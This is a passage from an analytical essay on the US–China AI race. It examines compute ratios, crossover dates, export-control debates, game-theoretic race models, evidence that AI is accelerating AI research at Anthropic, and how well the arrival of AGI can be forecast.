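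The same article warns that China's lag could grow to nine months, but it starts from a Mozilla estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were three to six months behind the frontier in September 2026. That estimate doesn't measure China's lag, because some open models are not Chinese and some Chinese models are not open. *2028* (2026), a policy paper from Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, says that Chinese labs increasingly keep their best models to themselves. American labs hold models back too, as Anthropic did when it released Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026. Comparisons of public models can therefore overstate or understate China's lag.

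The gap between American and Chinese models looks small on some benchmarks and large on others. Stanford's AI Index reported a 2.7 percent gap in March 2026 on Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. The best American model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese one 1,464. The percentage means little, because the zero on such a scale is arbitrary. Under the standard formula for these ratings, a 39-point difference means that people prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time. On Artificial Analysis's index, which combines many benchmarks, the leading public American model scored 65 in late November and the leading Chinese one 47. The firm had recently changed its method, so the scores don't show whether the gap is widening.

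The Institute for Progress also estimated that an American advantage of about 16-fold in training compute would give a lead of about 13 months. Chinese labs recover roughly half of this lead through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. On this estimate, even a very large advantage in compute gives the United States a lead of less than a year.

### When the advantage changes hands

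Invented numbers show how a rate of change turns into a date. Suppose the United States has 8 times as much compute as China, and the ratio shrinks by a factor of 1.3 every year. After t years the ratio is

R(t) = 8 / 1.3^t

If the trend continues, the advantage passes from one rival to the other when R(t) equals 1. This crossover date comes after ln 8 / ln 1.3, or about 7.9 years. The table compares this case with a slower decline and with one in which the advantage grows before it shrinks. All the figures are invented.

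| Years from now | Shrinks by 1.3 a year | Shrinks by 1.1 a year | Grows by 1.2 a year for four years, then shrinks by 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 6.0 | 13.8 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 3.7 | 5.8 |
| 12 | 0.34 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 22 | 0.02 | 1.0 | 0.15 |

With the fast decline, the United States has 3.6 times as much compute as China if AGI arrives in three years. If it arrives in twelve, China has about three times as much as the United States. With the slow decline, the United States is ahead in both cases, and its advantage lasts about 22 years. In that case, an assessor who is confident that AGI will arrive within 15 years can report an American lead without giving a date. The arrival date matters only when some plausible timelines put AGI before China overtakes the United States and others put it after.

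The crossover date depends much more on how fast the American advantage shrinks than on its starting size. If the advantage shrinks by a factor of 1.3 a year, starting at 16-fold instead of 8-fold delays the crossover by only 2.6 years. With an 8-fold start, slowing the decline to a factor of 1.1 a year delays it by 14 years. An assessor should therefore put more effort into measuring how fast the gap is changing than its exact size.

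The calculation also makes it harder to estimate P(L > H), the chance that an asymmetry outlasts the decision that relies on it. In the Soviet bomber example, officials knew roughly what H was. In the AGI case, H is the time until AGI arrives, or somewhat longer if capability rises slowly afterwards. No official can set it, so the assessor has to forecast both L and H.

Some real figures show the American lead shrinking slowly. Heffernan reports projections that the big American cloud companies will spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026, against $102 billion for China's major firms, a ratio of about 7.5. Analysts put Chinese growth at above 80 percent a year and American growth at roughly 76 percent. If the rates were exactly 80 and 76 percent, the ratio would shrink by only about 2 percent a year, and China would need about 90 years to catch up. This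 calculation isn't a forecast, but it shows that a rival can grow faster and still not catch up within any period that matters.

In compute, however, the measured gap is growing. The American share of new supply has risen since 2024, and if Huawei's output falls from 4 percent of Nvidia's to 1 percent in two years, Nvidia's advantage will have doubled each year. If these trends continue, China will never overtake the United States in compute, so anyone who expects it to needs to explain why the trends would reverse.

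### The claim that a late arrival favours China

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote a scenario of rapid AI progress in which China remains three to six months behind the United States through 2028. The group estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips and China 15 percent, and it expected these shares to stay about the same through 2027.

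According to the group, a five-to-one American advantage in compute gives a lead of only a few months because progress depends on how much compute one project can use, and American compute is scattered among competing companies. In its scenario, China starts to pool its chips in 2026 and gathers 10 percent of the world's compute in a single national effort, while the leading American company has 15 to 20 percent. The American advantage then falls from 5-fold to between 1.5-fold and 2-fold. The group calls this a conservative assumption, since it has China centralising almost completely and the United States hardly at all.

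The group expects the critical period in 2027 and 2028, when AI systems start to speed up AI research dramatically. China would then still depend partly on smuggled chips. It will be slow to replace them with its own because the most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML can build. If the United States continues to enforce its export controls poorly, the group thinks China may make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s. Strict enforcement, extended to key equipment and components, could delay China's independence in chipmaking until the late 2030s. The group accepts that China would be in a strong position if the acceleration came in the 2030s, partly because electricity would matter more by then.

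With weak enforcement, the group expects a slight American lead in 2027 to shrink to almost nothing by 2030. With strong enforcement, it expects a strong lead in 2027 to last until 2035 or longer. The crossover date therefore depends on policy as well as technology.

Since the group made these estimates, the chip figures have moved in America's favour. China's share of compute supplied since 2022 is closer to 10 percent than 15, and the American share of new compute has risen to 78 percent. This makes parity by 2030 less likely than the group thought, but the new figures are weak evidence about the late 2030s.

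The group's dismissal of talent is less convincing, because its own figures don't show that talent is negligible. It grants for the sake of argument that China might gain a two- to four-fold advantage in talent, but argues that this would barely matter because research also needs compute for experiments. In its model, using AI to increase the pool of researchers 1,000-fold speeds up progress only 25-fold. But if progress rises with a fixed power of the number of researchers, that power is about 0.47, and a four-fold advantage would make progress about 1.9 times as fast. If each extra researcher helps less than the last by more than this formula implies, the first four-fold increase would do even more. The group's model may not have this form, and the group also argues that ideas leak between countries so readily that neither side can keep a large lead in algorithms.

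### Reasons to doubt the catch-up

Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* argues that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for at least the next few years, because export controls on chipmaking equipment make Chinese chips expensive to mass-produce and the software for them is unstable and poorly documented. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, argues that Huawei cannot catch Nvidia, and he wants the export controls kept.

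These forecasts disagree with the AI Futures Project less than they seem to. Epoch's detailed comparison of Huawei and Nvidia ends in 2030, while the AI Futures Project thinks Chinese independence is possible in 2030 at the earliest. Epoch's evidence makes a crossover before 2030 very unlikely, but it cannot show whether China will master EUV lithography by 2035.

Writing for CSIS, Barath Harithas reverses the order, arguing that China can keep up in the near term but will struggle later. He reasons that to train a frontier model, a country needs enough chips in one place but doesn't need to match its rival's national total. When he wrote, the largest American training cluster had about 100,000 chips. He thought China could match that and possibly keep up as American clusters grew to 300,000 or 500,000. But by 2030 a single frontier model may require millions of chips, and China's mix of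 smuggled, modified and domestic chips would no longer be enough.

On this view, a late AGI favours the United States, even though CSIS and the AI Futures Project both expect China to concentrate its chips. They disagree about whether Chinese manufacturing can grow faster than the number of chips a frontier model needs. Evidence so far suggests that CSIS was too optimistic about China's near future, at least for domestic chips. Epoch estimates that Huawei's AI data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the largest American one, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. That is far from parity, but one site cannot settle the matter, particularly as Chinese labs have trained models abroad.

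Harithas also warns against short-termism. Since nobody knows when advanced AI will arrive, he wants policymakers not to celebrate early victories in a contest that may only have begun. He thinks that if China is blocked from using one technology, it might bypass it, as its carmakers did when they came to lead in electric vehicles without mastering the combustion engine. China might find algorithms that need much less compute, or a way to make advanced chips without ASML's technology. The history of X-ray lithography is a good reason for caution. IBM and Bell Labs invested heavily in it in the 1980s because engineers thought optical methods were near their limits, but optical methods kept improving for decades.

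He adds that China has reason to hide a breakthrough, and that the United States may not discover one until a year or two after it happens. If the gap starts to close in secret in 2031, an assessor who relies on the measured trend may still report in 2032 that it is widening.

### Whether chip policy can take effect in time

The AI Futures Project's two crossover dates rest on the assumption that policy can act soon enough to matter. In a 2025 online debate, a critic of American chip policy argued that it cannot, whether AGI comes early or late. If AI progress accelerates sharply before 2028, the critic wrote, where the chips will be is already settled, because factories and power stations take most of a decade to have an effect. If progress is gradual, the critic argued, trade will defeat the controls over time. Chips will move to wherever they earn the most, and restrictions will only raise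 their price, as sanctions on Russian oil have done. Chips a quarter as efficient could still be worth running where electricity cost less than a quarter as much. The benefits would then go mainly to whoever used AI best.

A defender of export controls replied that the critic had left out the years in between. China could probably catch up in chipmaking after 2035 but was much less likely to do so before then, so controls could matter a great deal if AGI arrived within the decade. The defender added that controls could be useful without stopping every chip. If American and Chinese models were equally good but the United States had ten times the compute, it could run ten times as many AI agents. Similarly, Russia had continued to sell its oil under sanctions, but at $15 to $20 a barrel below the world price.

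Another defender explained how long each kind of control takes to work. A company needs perhaps 6 to 12 months to buy and install chips, and 6 to 18 months to develop a model with them. Controls imposed on chips in 2025 could therefore affect Chinese models by about 2027. Controls on chipmaking equipment take longer, because they first have to reduce chip production. Equipment controls imposed in 2025 would begin to reduce production in the late 2020s and would affect models around 2030. Controls on memory and design software would probably fall in between. The ban on selling EUV machines to China dates from 2019, and in this defender's view it was clearly holding SMIC back by 2023.

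The critic conceded that chips are not an ordinary commodity, because buyers cannot check them for hidden back doors, and that rented chips are a poorer substitute for owned ones than the critic had assumed. The critic also accepted the defender's estimates of the delays, and came to think that export controls would probably matter but that policies to move chip production probably would not. The critic still objected that equipment controls that start to affect AI in 2030 come too late for anyone who expects the decisive period in 2029 or 2030. The critic also still found the whole question very unclear and wanted advocates to explain how their policies depended on timelines.

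The defenders had the stronger argument, mainly because each control is useful during a different period. A chip control works from a year or two after it starts until China can make enough good chips itself. An equipment control takes about five years to work, but it can delay the point at which China no longer needs foreign chips. Two officials could therefore agree on every figure about the present competition and still need different policies. One who expects AGI in 2028 should care most about smuggled and rented chips, while one who expects it in 2036 should care more about equipment.

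### Timelines behind the main strategies

People disagree in a similar way about how widely the United States should share its AI technology with countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. *The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, draws on interviews with dozens of people in companies, universities and governments, and describes three broad strategies. Supporters of control want to keep advanced chips and models within a small group of allies. Supporters of diffusion want to sell American technology widely before Chinese firms take the market. A middle group would give countries access in exchange for concessions, such as adopting security rules or distancing themselves from Huawei.

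He found that expected timelines often separate the first two camps. Supporters of control often think that breakthroughs are a few years away and could suddenly put the leading country far ahead, so they value even a short delay to a rival. Supporters of diffusion sometimes expect AI to spread through economies over decades, as electricity did, and doubt that a brief delay would matter. They point out that Britain tried to restrict exports of textile machinery during the Industrial Revolution but mostly limited its own firms' markets. Commercial interests also divide the camps. Control would reduce sales for several of the companies that favour diffusion, and they might oppose it whatever they believed about AGI.

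The middle group also relies on a forecast. Bargaining works only while other countries cannot buy good chips elsewhere, so its supporters want deals before Chinese production grows. If Epoch is right about Huawei, these supporters have until at least 2030. Winter-Levy himself says forecasts of Chinese capability need wide error bars.

Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028 and describes two scenarios for that year. In the first, the United States has tightened its export controls and stopped Chinese labs from distilling American models, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the second, the United States has left the loopholes open, and Chinese models are only a few months behind while China adopts them faster. The paper's introduction describes China as "even overtaking America", but the scenario itself does not. Anthropic calls 2026 a likely "breakaway opportunity" and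 warns that the chance to secure a long lead may not last.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these conclusions, because it sells frontier models in competition with Chinese labs and asks the government to restrict those labs' chips, punish distillation and promote American AI abroad. Its claim that Chinese chipmaking is far behind agrees with independent estimates, so an assessor can accept that part. The 24-month lead needs more scrutiny. The Institute for Progress estimates that a 16-fold advantage in compute gives a lead of 13 months if distillation stops completely. If each doubling of the advantage adds the same number of months, a 24-month lead would require an advantage of about 170-fold. Anthropic would presumably answer that AI systems will soon do much of the research and make a compute advantage compound. That is possible, but it is a forecast about the speed of progress.

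The closing window that Anthropic warns about is also a result of American policy and has little to do with Chinese factories. Even in its second scenario, China's chip production is weak, and the country keeps up by using American chips and the answers of American models. Both scenarios are set in 2028, so they show how policy could change the outcome on that date, but not how a later date would change it. If Anthropic had set the same two policies in 2038, it would have had to decide whether China could make its own chips by then.

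Anthropic's date of 2028 comes before the AI Futures Project's dates for Chinese chip independence, while the decades-long timelines of some supporters of diffusion extend past them. An assessor who considers all of these plausible cannot say who is ahead without specifying when AGI arrives. If it arrives before about 2030, the assessor can say that the United States will have more compute, because even in the AI Futures Project's weak-enforcement case, China only draws level by then. For later dates, the assessor would need to forecast Chinese manufacturing in the 2030s, and the current trend in chip production is not enough to do that.

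## Does the speed of progress after AGI matter more than the date?

The Institute for Progress estimates that the American advantage in compute gives the United States a lead of about 6.5 months, or 13 without distillation. How much that lead matters depends on how fast AI improves during those months. If capability rises slowly once AGI exists, the second country will soon have something nearly as good, but if it rises steeply, the first country could be far ahead by the time its rival builds AGI.

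### What a lead of a few months is worth

Let L be the lead in months and d the number of months in which capability doubles. A follower who is L months behind has missed L/d doublings, so the leader is ahead by a factor of

gap = 2^(L/d)

| Capability doubles every | 4-month lead | 6.5-month lead | 13-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 4 months | 2 | 3.1 | 9.5 |
| 1 month | 16 | 91 | 8,192 |

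A four-month lead is almost negligible when capability doubles every year but very large when it doubles every month. For a fixed lead, halving the doubling time squares the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's.

The formula assumes that the follower repeats the leader's progress exactly L months later, so a large gap may not last. Suppose capability normally doubles every four months, but the leader goes through a four-month burst in which it doubles every month. A follower four months behind has half the leader's capability when the burst begins and a sixteenth when it ends. Four months later, the follower has gone through the same burst and is back at half. The leader would have to use those few months to gain something permanent, for example by stopping the rival from following.

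The lead could also lengthen. If the leader's AI speeds up the leader's research while the rival continues at the old pace, the two no longer follow the same path. If the leader's capability doubles every two months and the rival's every four, a twofold lead in capability becomes a sixteenfold lead within a year.

The formula also assumes that nothing leaks. If the follower can halve its delay by stealing or copying, the gap shrinks to its square root, from 16 to 4. But leaks can also speed up progress. The mathematical model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) implies that when organisations share improvements, the whole field can enter a self-amplifying phase even if no organisation would do so alone.

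Finally, the measure has to track power, and the usual measures may not. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines capability as the exponential of that score, which is convenient for its equations. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), so by this definition it is about nine million times as capable. Yet Anthropic's engineers thought that using Claude made them roughly four times as productive. The paper's main result does not depend on this definition, but a claim that one country's AI is "16 times as capable" as another's depends on how capability is defined.

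### How AI could speed up its own development

Better algorithms produce more capable models, which then help researchers find even better algorithms. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than people could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Cunningham and colleagues reply that it might not, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

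They start from algorithmic efficiency, A, which rises when developers need less compute to reach a given level of capability. For example, the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. They then ask how much faster new improvements arrive when A is 1 percent higher and the numbers of researchers and chips stay the same. Economists call this kind of ratio an elasticity. It has two parts here:

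E = (direct effect of A on discovery) + (effect of capability on discovery) × (effect of A on capability)

The direct effect is usually below 1, because people find the easy ideas first. In farming and semiconductors it is well below 1, and those industries need more and more research effort to keep growing at a steady rate. The product on the right is the feedback loop through AI. If this loop raises E above 1, progress accelerates even without more people or chips, which the economists call "self-sustaining acceleration".

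The further E is above 1, the more abrupt that would be. If E stays constant, each doubling of A takes 2^(1−E) times as long as the one before. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes a year.

| E | Months taken by the first four doublings | Later course |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12, 13.8, 15.8, 18.2 | Progress keeps slowing |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | Steady exponential growth |
| 1.2 | 12, 10.4, 9.1, 7.9 | All further doublings fit into about 8 years |
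| 2 | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 | All further doublings fit into 2 years |

In the last two rows A would become infinite on a definite date, which cannot happen in reality, so something must lower E before then. The rows still differ greatly for a rival four months behind, which would stay fairly close for several years with E at 1.2 but have much less time to respond with E at 2.

Several bottlenecks could lower E. Suppose two processes each use half of the compute that goes into training a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient would make training 1.8 times as efficient, and even making it infinitely efficient would only double the efficiency of training. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up the parts of research that are easy to check and progress is then limited by the rest. Something similar has already happened at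 Anthropic, where people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

Chips are another possible bottleneck, because AIs doing research need them for experiments just as people do. In 2024, OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research compute for experiments and other training that did not directly produce a public model. Some algorithms also improve results only in very large training runs, so a lab that discovered them would need more compute to benefit. If these limits are tight, the feedback loop favours the country with more chips, and the American advantage in compute matters more than today's lead of a few months suggests.

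A slower loop runs through the economy. Better AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which improve AI further. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop could also accelerate progress, even if the loop through algorithms is weak. But the economic loop can only run as fast as companies can raise money and build data centres. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

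### Whether the loop is strong enough yet

To estimate how strong the loop is now, Cunningham and colleagues rewrite the condition as three numbers whose product must exceed 1. They put the first, the return to research effort, at about 1, since algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The second is the effect of efficiency on capability, which they put at 6.5 because they estimate that tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points to a model's score on Epoch's index. The third is how much research effort rises with each extra point, which must be more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

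Nobody has measured it properly, so the economists compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose effect on productivity was not clearly above zero, with recent models, for which Anthropic's engineers reported a four-fold gain. A four-fold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. That makes the product roughly 0.6, which means the loop is not yet self-sustaining. They think the four-fold figure is very likely too high, so the true value may be lower still, but they also think it has been rising.

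This conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9 and 15 percent suggests. In one of the estimates the economists cite, algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. With their other numbers unchanged, the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, and the loop would already be self-sustaining. The threshold could equally be too low, because faster growth in research effort raises it, and effort has probably grown faster than the calculation assumes. OpenAI says that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months.

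Two of the economists work at METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models. In a METR note (2026), they call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration, which seems right.

The strongest argument for diminishing returns comes from how AI agents perform when they work alone. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent to a robot that picks the low-hanging apples and leaves the rest. METR tested this with a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which people had achieved a 33-fold speedup over 82 steps. METR gave six AI models the already optimised program and up to $10,000 each. The models made only small contributions, The Decoder reports, while people had needed roughly 16 hours of work for each further 1 percent. Because the test started after the easy gains were gone,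 it measures independent research well but is a poor guide to how much AI helps researchers who choose the problems themselves.

### What Anthropic, OpenAI and METR have reported

Most of the direct evidence comes from the companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed publishing regular figures on how much of its research AI performs. The company said Claude "led" 26 percent of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at this level, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic based the figure on internal records such as Slack messages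 and acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work.

The share of work that AI leads is a poor guide to the speed of research. If that 26 percent took no time and the rest went at the old pace, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. Anthropic also reported that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but more code does not necessarily mean more discoveries.

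Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for the speed of its AI progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) says Anthropic crosses this threshold if its progress is, or soon will be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In a public report in August, the company said that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the confidential version of that report put the central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher.

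METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI and found no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would stop it over the next year. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but says they might already have crossed the threshold.

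This is better evidence than the company's own claims, but outsiders can check little of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing it would show others how to go faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). If he is right, that knowledge could leak, which makes the assumption that the lead stays intact doubtful.

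Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR treats the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 with models from other labs included. Most of the tasks have clear answers, so messier work may have sped up less.

Employees who used Anthropic's best internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If these answers measured research effort, a doubling would push the loop past the economists' threshold unless the newer model scored at least five points more on Epoch's index. But the answers came from informal polls and interviews. If staff had produced 12 times as much useful research, progress should have sped up by more than a factor of 1.9, unless other bottlenecks absorbed most of the gain.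 The answers are therefore better evidence that AI's effect on productivity is growing than of how much it has grown.

OpenAI has published less about results and more about effort. It says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced an OpenAI chart on which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. These figures, which OpenAI reported itself, show that its researchers consider the agents worth paying for, but they don't show how much faster its models are improving.

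Cotra, who works at METR but was not part of the investigation, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold and that, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But progress at twice the old speed could be a burst that soon ends, and it doesn't establish that E is above 1. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* presents a model in which rapid progress can occur without self-amplification, and self-amplification can begin before anyone sees an acceleration. An assessor who watches only the pace could therefore infer self-amplification that isn't happening or miss it when it begins.

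### RAND's model of the race

Speed also affects how rivals behave before AGI arrives. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two identical countries that each choose between a baseline and an accelerated programme without knowing the other's choice. Acceleration means putting less effort into reducing risk. The country that builds AGI first receives a payoff A (which here does not stand for algorithmic efficiency), and the other receives B for adopting the technology later. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country is first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss c, which represents catastrophes such as losing control of the AI or a war between great powers.

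Invented numbers make the results easier to follow. Let A be 10, B be 2 and x be 0.25.

| Choices | One country's payoff if c = 1 | If c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose baseline | 6 | 6 |
| It accelerates and its rival does not | 7 | 5 |
| Its rival accelerates and it does not | 3 | 1 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |

With the low cost, each country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, so both accelerate and get 5 when they could have had 6. This is a prisoner's dilemma. With the high cost, mutual restraint becomes stable, because a country that breaks it falls from 6 to 5. But mutual acceleration is stable too. A country that expects its rival to accelerate will pay the cost in any case, so it might as well improve its chance of being first. In general, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when

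(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and otherwise they have a coordination problem, which they can solve if each can verify what the other is doing.

This condition includes neither the date of AGI nor the speed of later progress, but speed affects A − B, the value of being first. If the leader's capability doubles every month, the second country may get little, which makes A − B large. If progress is slow and the technology spreads easily, B is close to A. In the example, raising B from 2 to 8 turns the race into a coordination problem even with the low cost. A government that expects a fast takeoff could therefore enter a race years before AGI exists, whether or not it is right.

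Abraham and colleagues add the date in a second version, in which the countries choose a programme and keep to it until AGI arrives. In each round there is a probability p that AGI does not arrive, and each country earns something from ordinary AI progress while it waits. If both hold back, each earns C per round. A country that accelerates alone earns F. Mutual restraint is then stable when

((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F

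If a round is a year, p = 0.9 means an average wait of ten years and p = 0.5 means two. In the low-cost example, where the middle bracket equals 1, the yearly payoff from restraint must exceed the payoff from acceleration by only 0.11 with the ten-year wait, but by 1 with the two-year wait. Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation is easier when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon.

That conclusion holds for the prisoner's dilemma but not in general. When the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the value of racing, the bracket is negative, and an early date makes restraint easier. Suppose the bracket is −1 and accelerating earns 0.5 more per year until AGI arrives. Both countries can hold back if the wait is two years, because the danger is close, but over ten years the extra profit outweighs the danger and gives each a reason to accelerate. An early date can therefore make rivals more or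 less likely to race, depending on how large they think the prize and the danger are.

In the model, AGI is a sudden break from existing AI and ends the game, so the model cannot represent a long period of rapid improvement or a follower who catches up. It also lets acceleration change who wins but not when AGI arrives, and it gives both countries the same beliefs about risk and reward, which Washington and Beijing are unlikely to share. Abraham and colleagues point out that the model also combines the benefits of inventing AGI with those of spreading it through the economy, although the United States may be concentrating on the first and China on the second.

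### The case that power follows adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the idea of a sudden break. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish inventing better AI methods from building useful products, and both of these from adoption by people and organisations. An advance in methods can take months, but adoption takes years or decades because people must learn new skills, firms must change how they work, and governments must write new rules.

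Electricity is their best historical example. When factory owners replaced a central steam engine with a central electric motor, they gained little. The large gains came decades later, after owners redesigned their buildings and workflows so that each machine could have its own motor. Better motors alone would not have shortened the wait much.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that much of the knowledge needed to use AI well doesn't exist yet, and that organisations can acquire it only by trying things in the world. A hospital can't learn how often an AI system misleads its doctors just by running the system faster. In medicine and other fields where errors are dangerous, institutions have good reason to adopt AI slowly, and regulators often require them to. A model that passes a professional examination may still be unable to do most of the job, because examinations test what is easy to test.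 On this view, even if a feedback loop exists inside an AI company, the economy and most of a country's power could still change at an ordinary pace.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding applies a similar argument to great powers. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries rise economically by spreading a general-purpose technology across many industries, and that dominating the newest industry matters less. Germany led the world in chemistry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding attributes this to the wider spread of machine-based production in the United States, which had trained large numbers of ordinary engineers. Japan later excelled in electronics but did not overtake the United States, which made better use of computers across its economy. For AI, this suggests that an assessor should compare how many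 people in each country can apply the technology, and pay less attention to which country had the best model in a given month.

Current evidence supports part of this case. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by only 1.4 percent over the next three. The economists' model is consistent with this outcome because it allows narrow skills such as programming to accelerate while broader ones lag. But coding agents have existed only since early 2025, so the survey is weak evidence about their future effects.

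The diffusion argument is harder to apply to military and intelligence uses. A government could use a much better AI to break into foreign networks before AI had spread through the rest of its economy, and one agency with enough computers might be sufficient. A narrow acceleration would also be most likely in software. The United States built the atomic bomb with a large industrial base, but nuclear physics did not have to spread through the American economy before the weapon changed the balance of power. Ding's cases concern economic leadership over several decades, so they do not rule out a military shock in the meantime.

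Suppose a country's benefit from AI is the capability of its models multiplied by the share of useful tasks for which it has adopted them. If China had adopted AI for eight times as many tasks as the United States, it could offset three doublings of capability. That is a 12-month American lead if capability doubles every four months, but only a three-month lead if it doubles every month. These numbers are invented, and Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly object that capability and adoption do not simply multiply, because a more capable model is no use to an organisation that cannot trust it. But unless adoption limits the benefit in that way, fast enough progress would eventually outweigh any advantage in adoption.

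### What evidence would separate the two views

Net assessment is better suited to the world that Ding, Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Engineering education and the habits of firms change slowly, differ between countries, and leave records that an assessor can follow for twenty years. The arrival date would matter less in that world, because being first by a few months would bring little advantage. If capability doubled every month or two, the date would matter a great deal, because whoever led then could gain a large advantage. An assessor who leaves out the date has therefore usually assumed that progress after AGI will be slow.

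Better measurements inside AI companies would help to test that assumption. The most useful would be how much each improvement in the models raises research output, which Cunningham and colleagues would like to see measured in a randomised trial. They also ask companies to publish how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI agents. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of labour. If the output gain per point climbed well above 15 percent and stayed there as experiments became scarcer, the case for a fast takeoff would be much stronger.

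If the loop strongly favours whoever has the best AI, the leader's advantage over rivals, measured in months, should grow. China's lag has been fairly stable at about six months, which is some evidence against such a strong advantage. However, that figure comes mostly from models the public can use, and the acceleration METR found at Anthropic involved several unreleased models.

If models continued to improve at twice the old pace for several years while productivity barely moved, even in companies that had adopted them early, Narayanan and Kapoor's diffusion view would look right about the economy. This evidence would take years to collect, though, while a fast takeoff might give little warning. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, warns that an extreme intelligence explosion may be hard either to detect or to rule out in advance,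 and that outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies choose to publish. An assessor therefore could not rule out a fast takeoff on the basis of a few more years of weak productivity figures.

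## How well can the arrival of AGI be forecast?

An assessor loses little by leaving out the date of AGI's arrival unless somebody can forecast it. In that case the omission matters a great deal, because the American advantage in compute looks safe until about 2030 and much less certain after that. About 80 people from government, companies and research institutes discussed the question at a forum in the US Capitol in September 2025. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), some of them warned against basing policy on any single timeline, because forecasts of AGI have a long history of being wrong. That warning is better supported than the claim, made by several participants, that experts' dates have consistently moved closer as AI has improved.

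### The newest forecasts

The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will reach milestones such as the Superhuman AI Researcher, which exists when the leading AI company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. Another milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and the group treats it as AGI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on November 10, gives the group's latest dates, which assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

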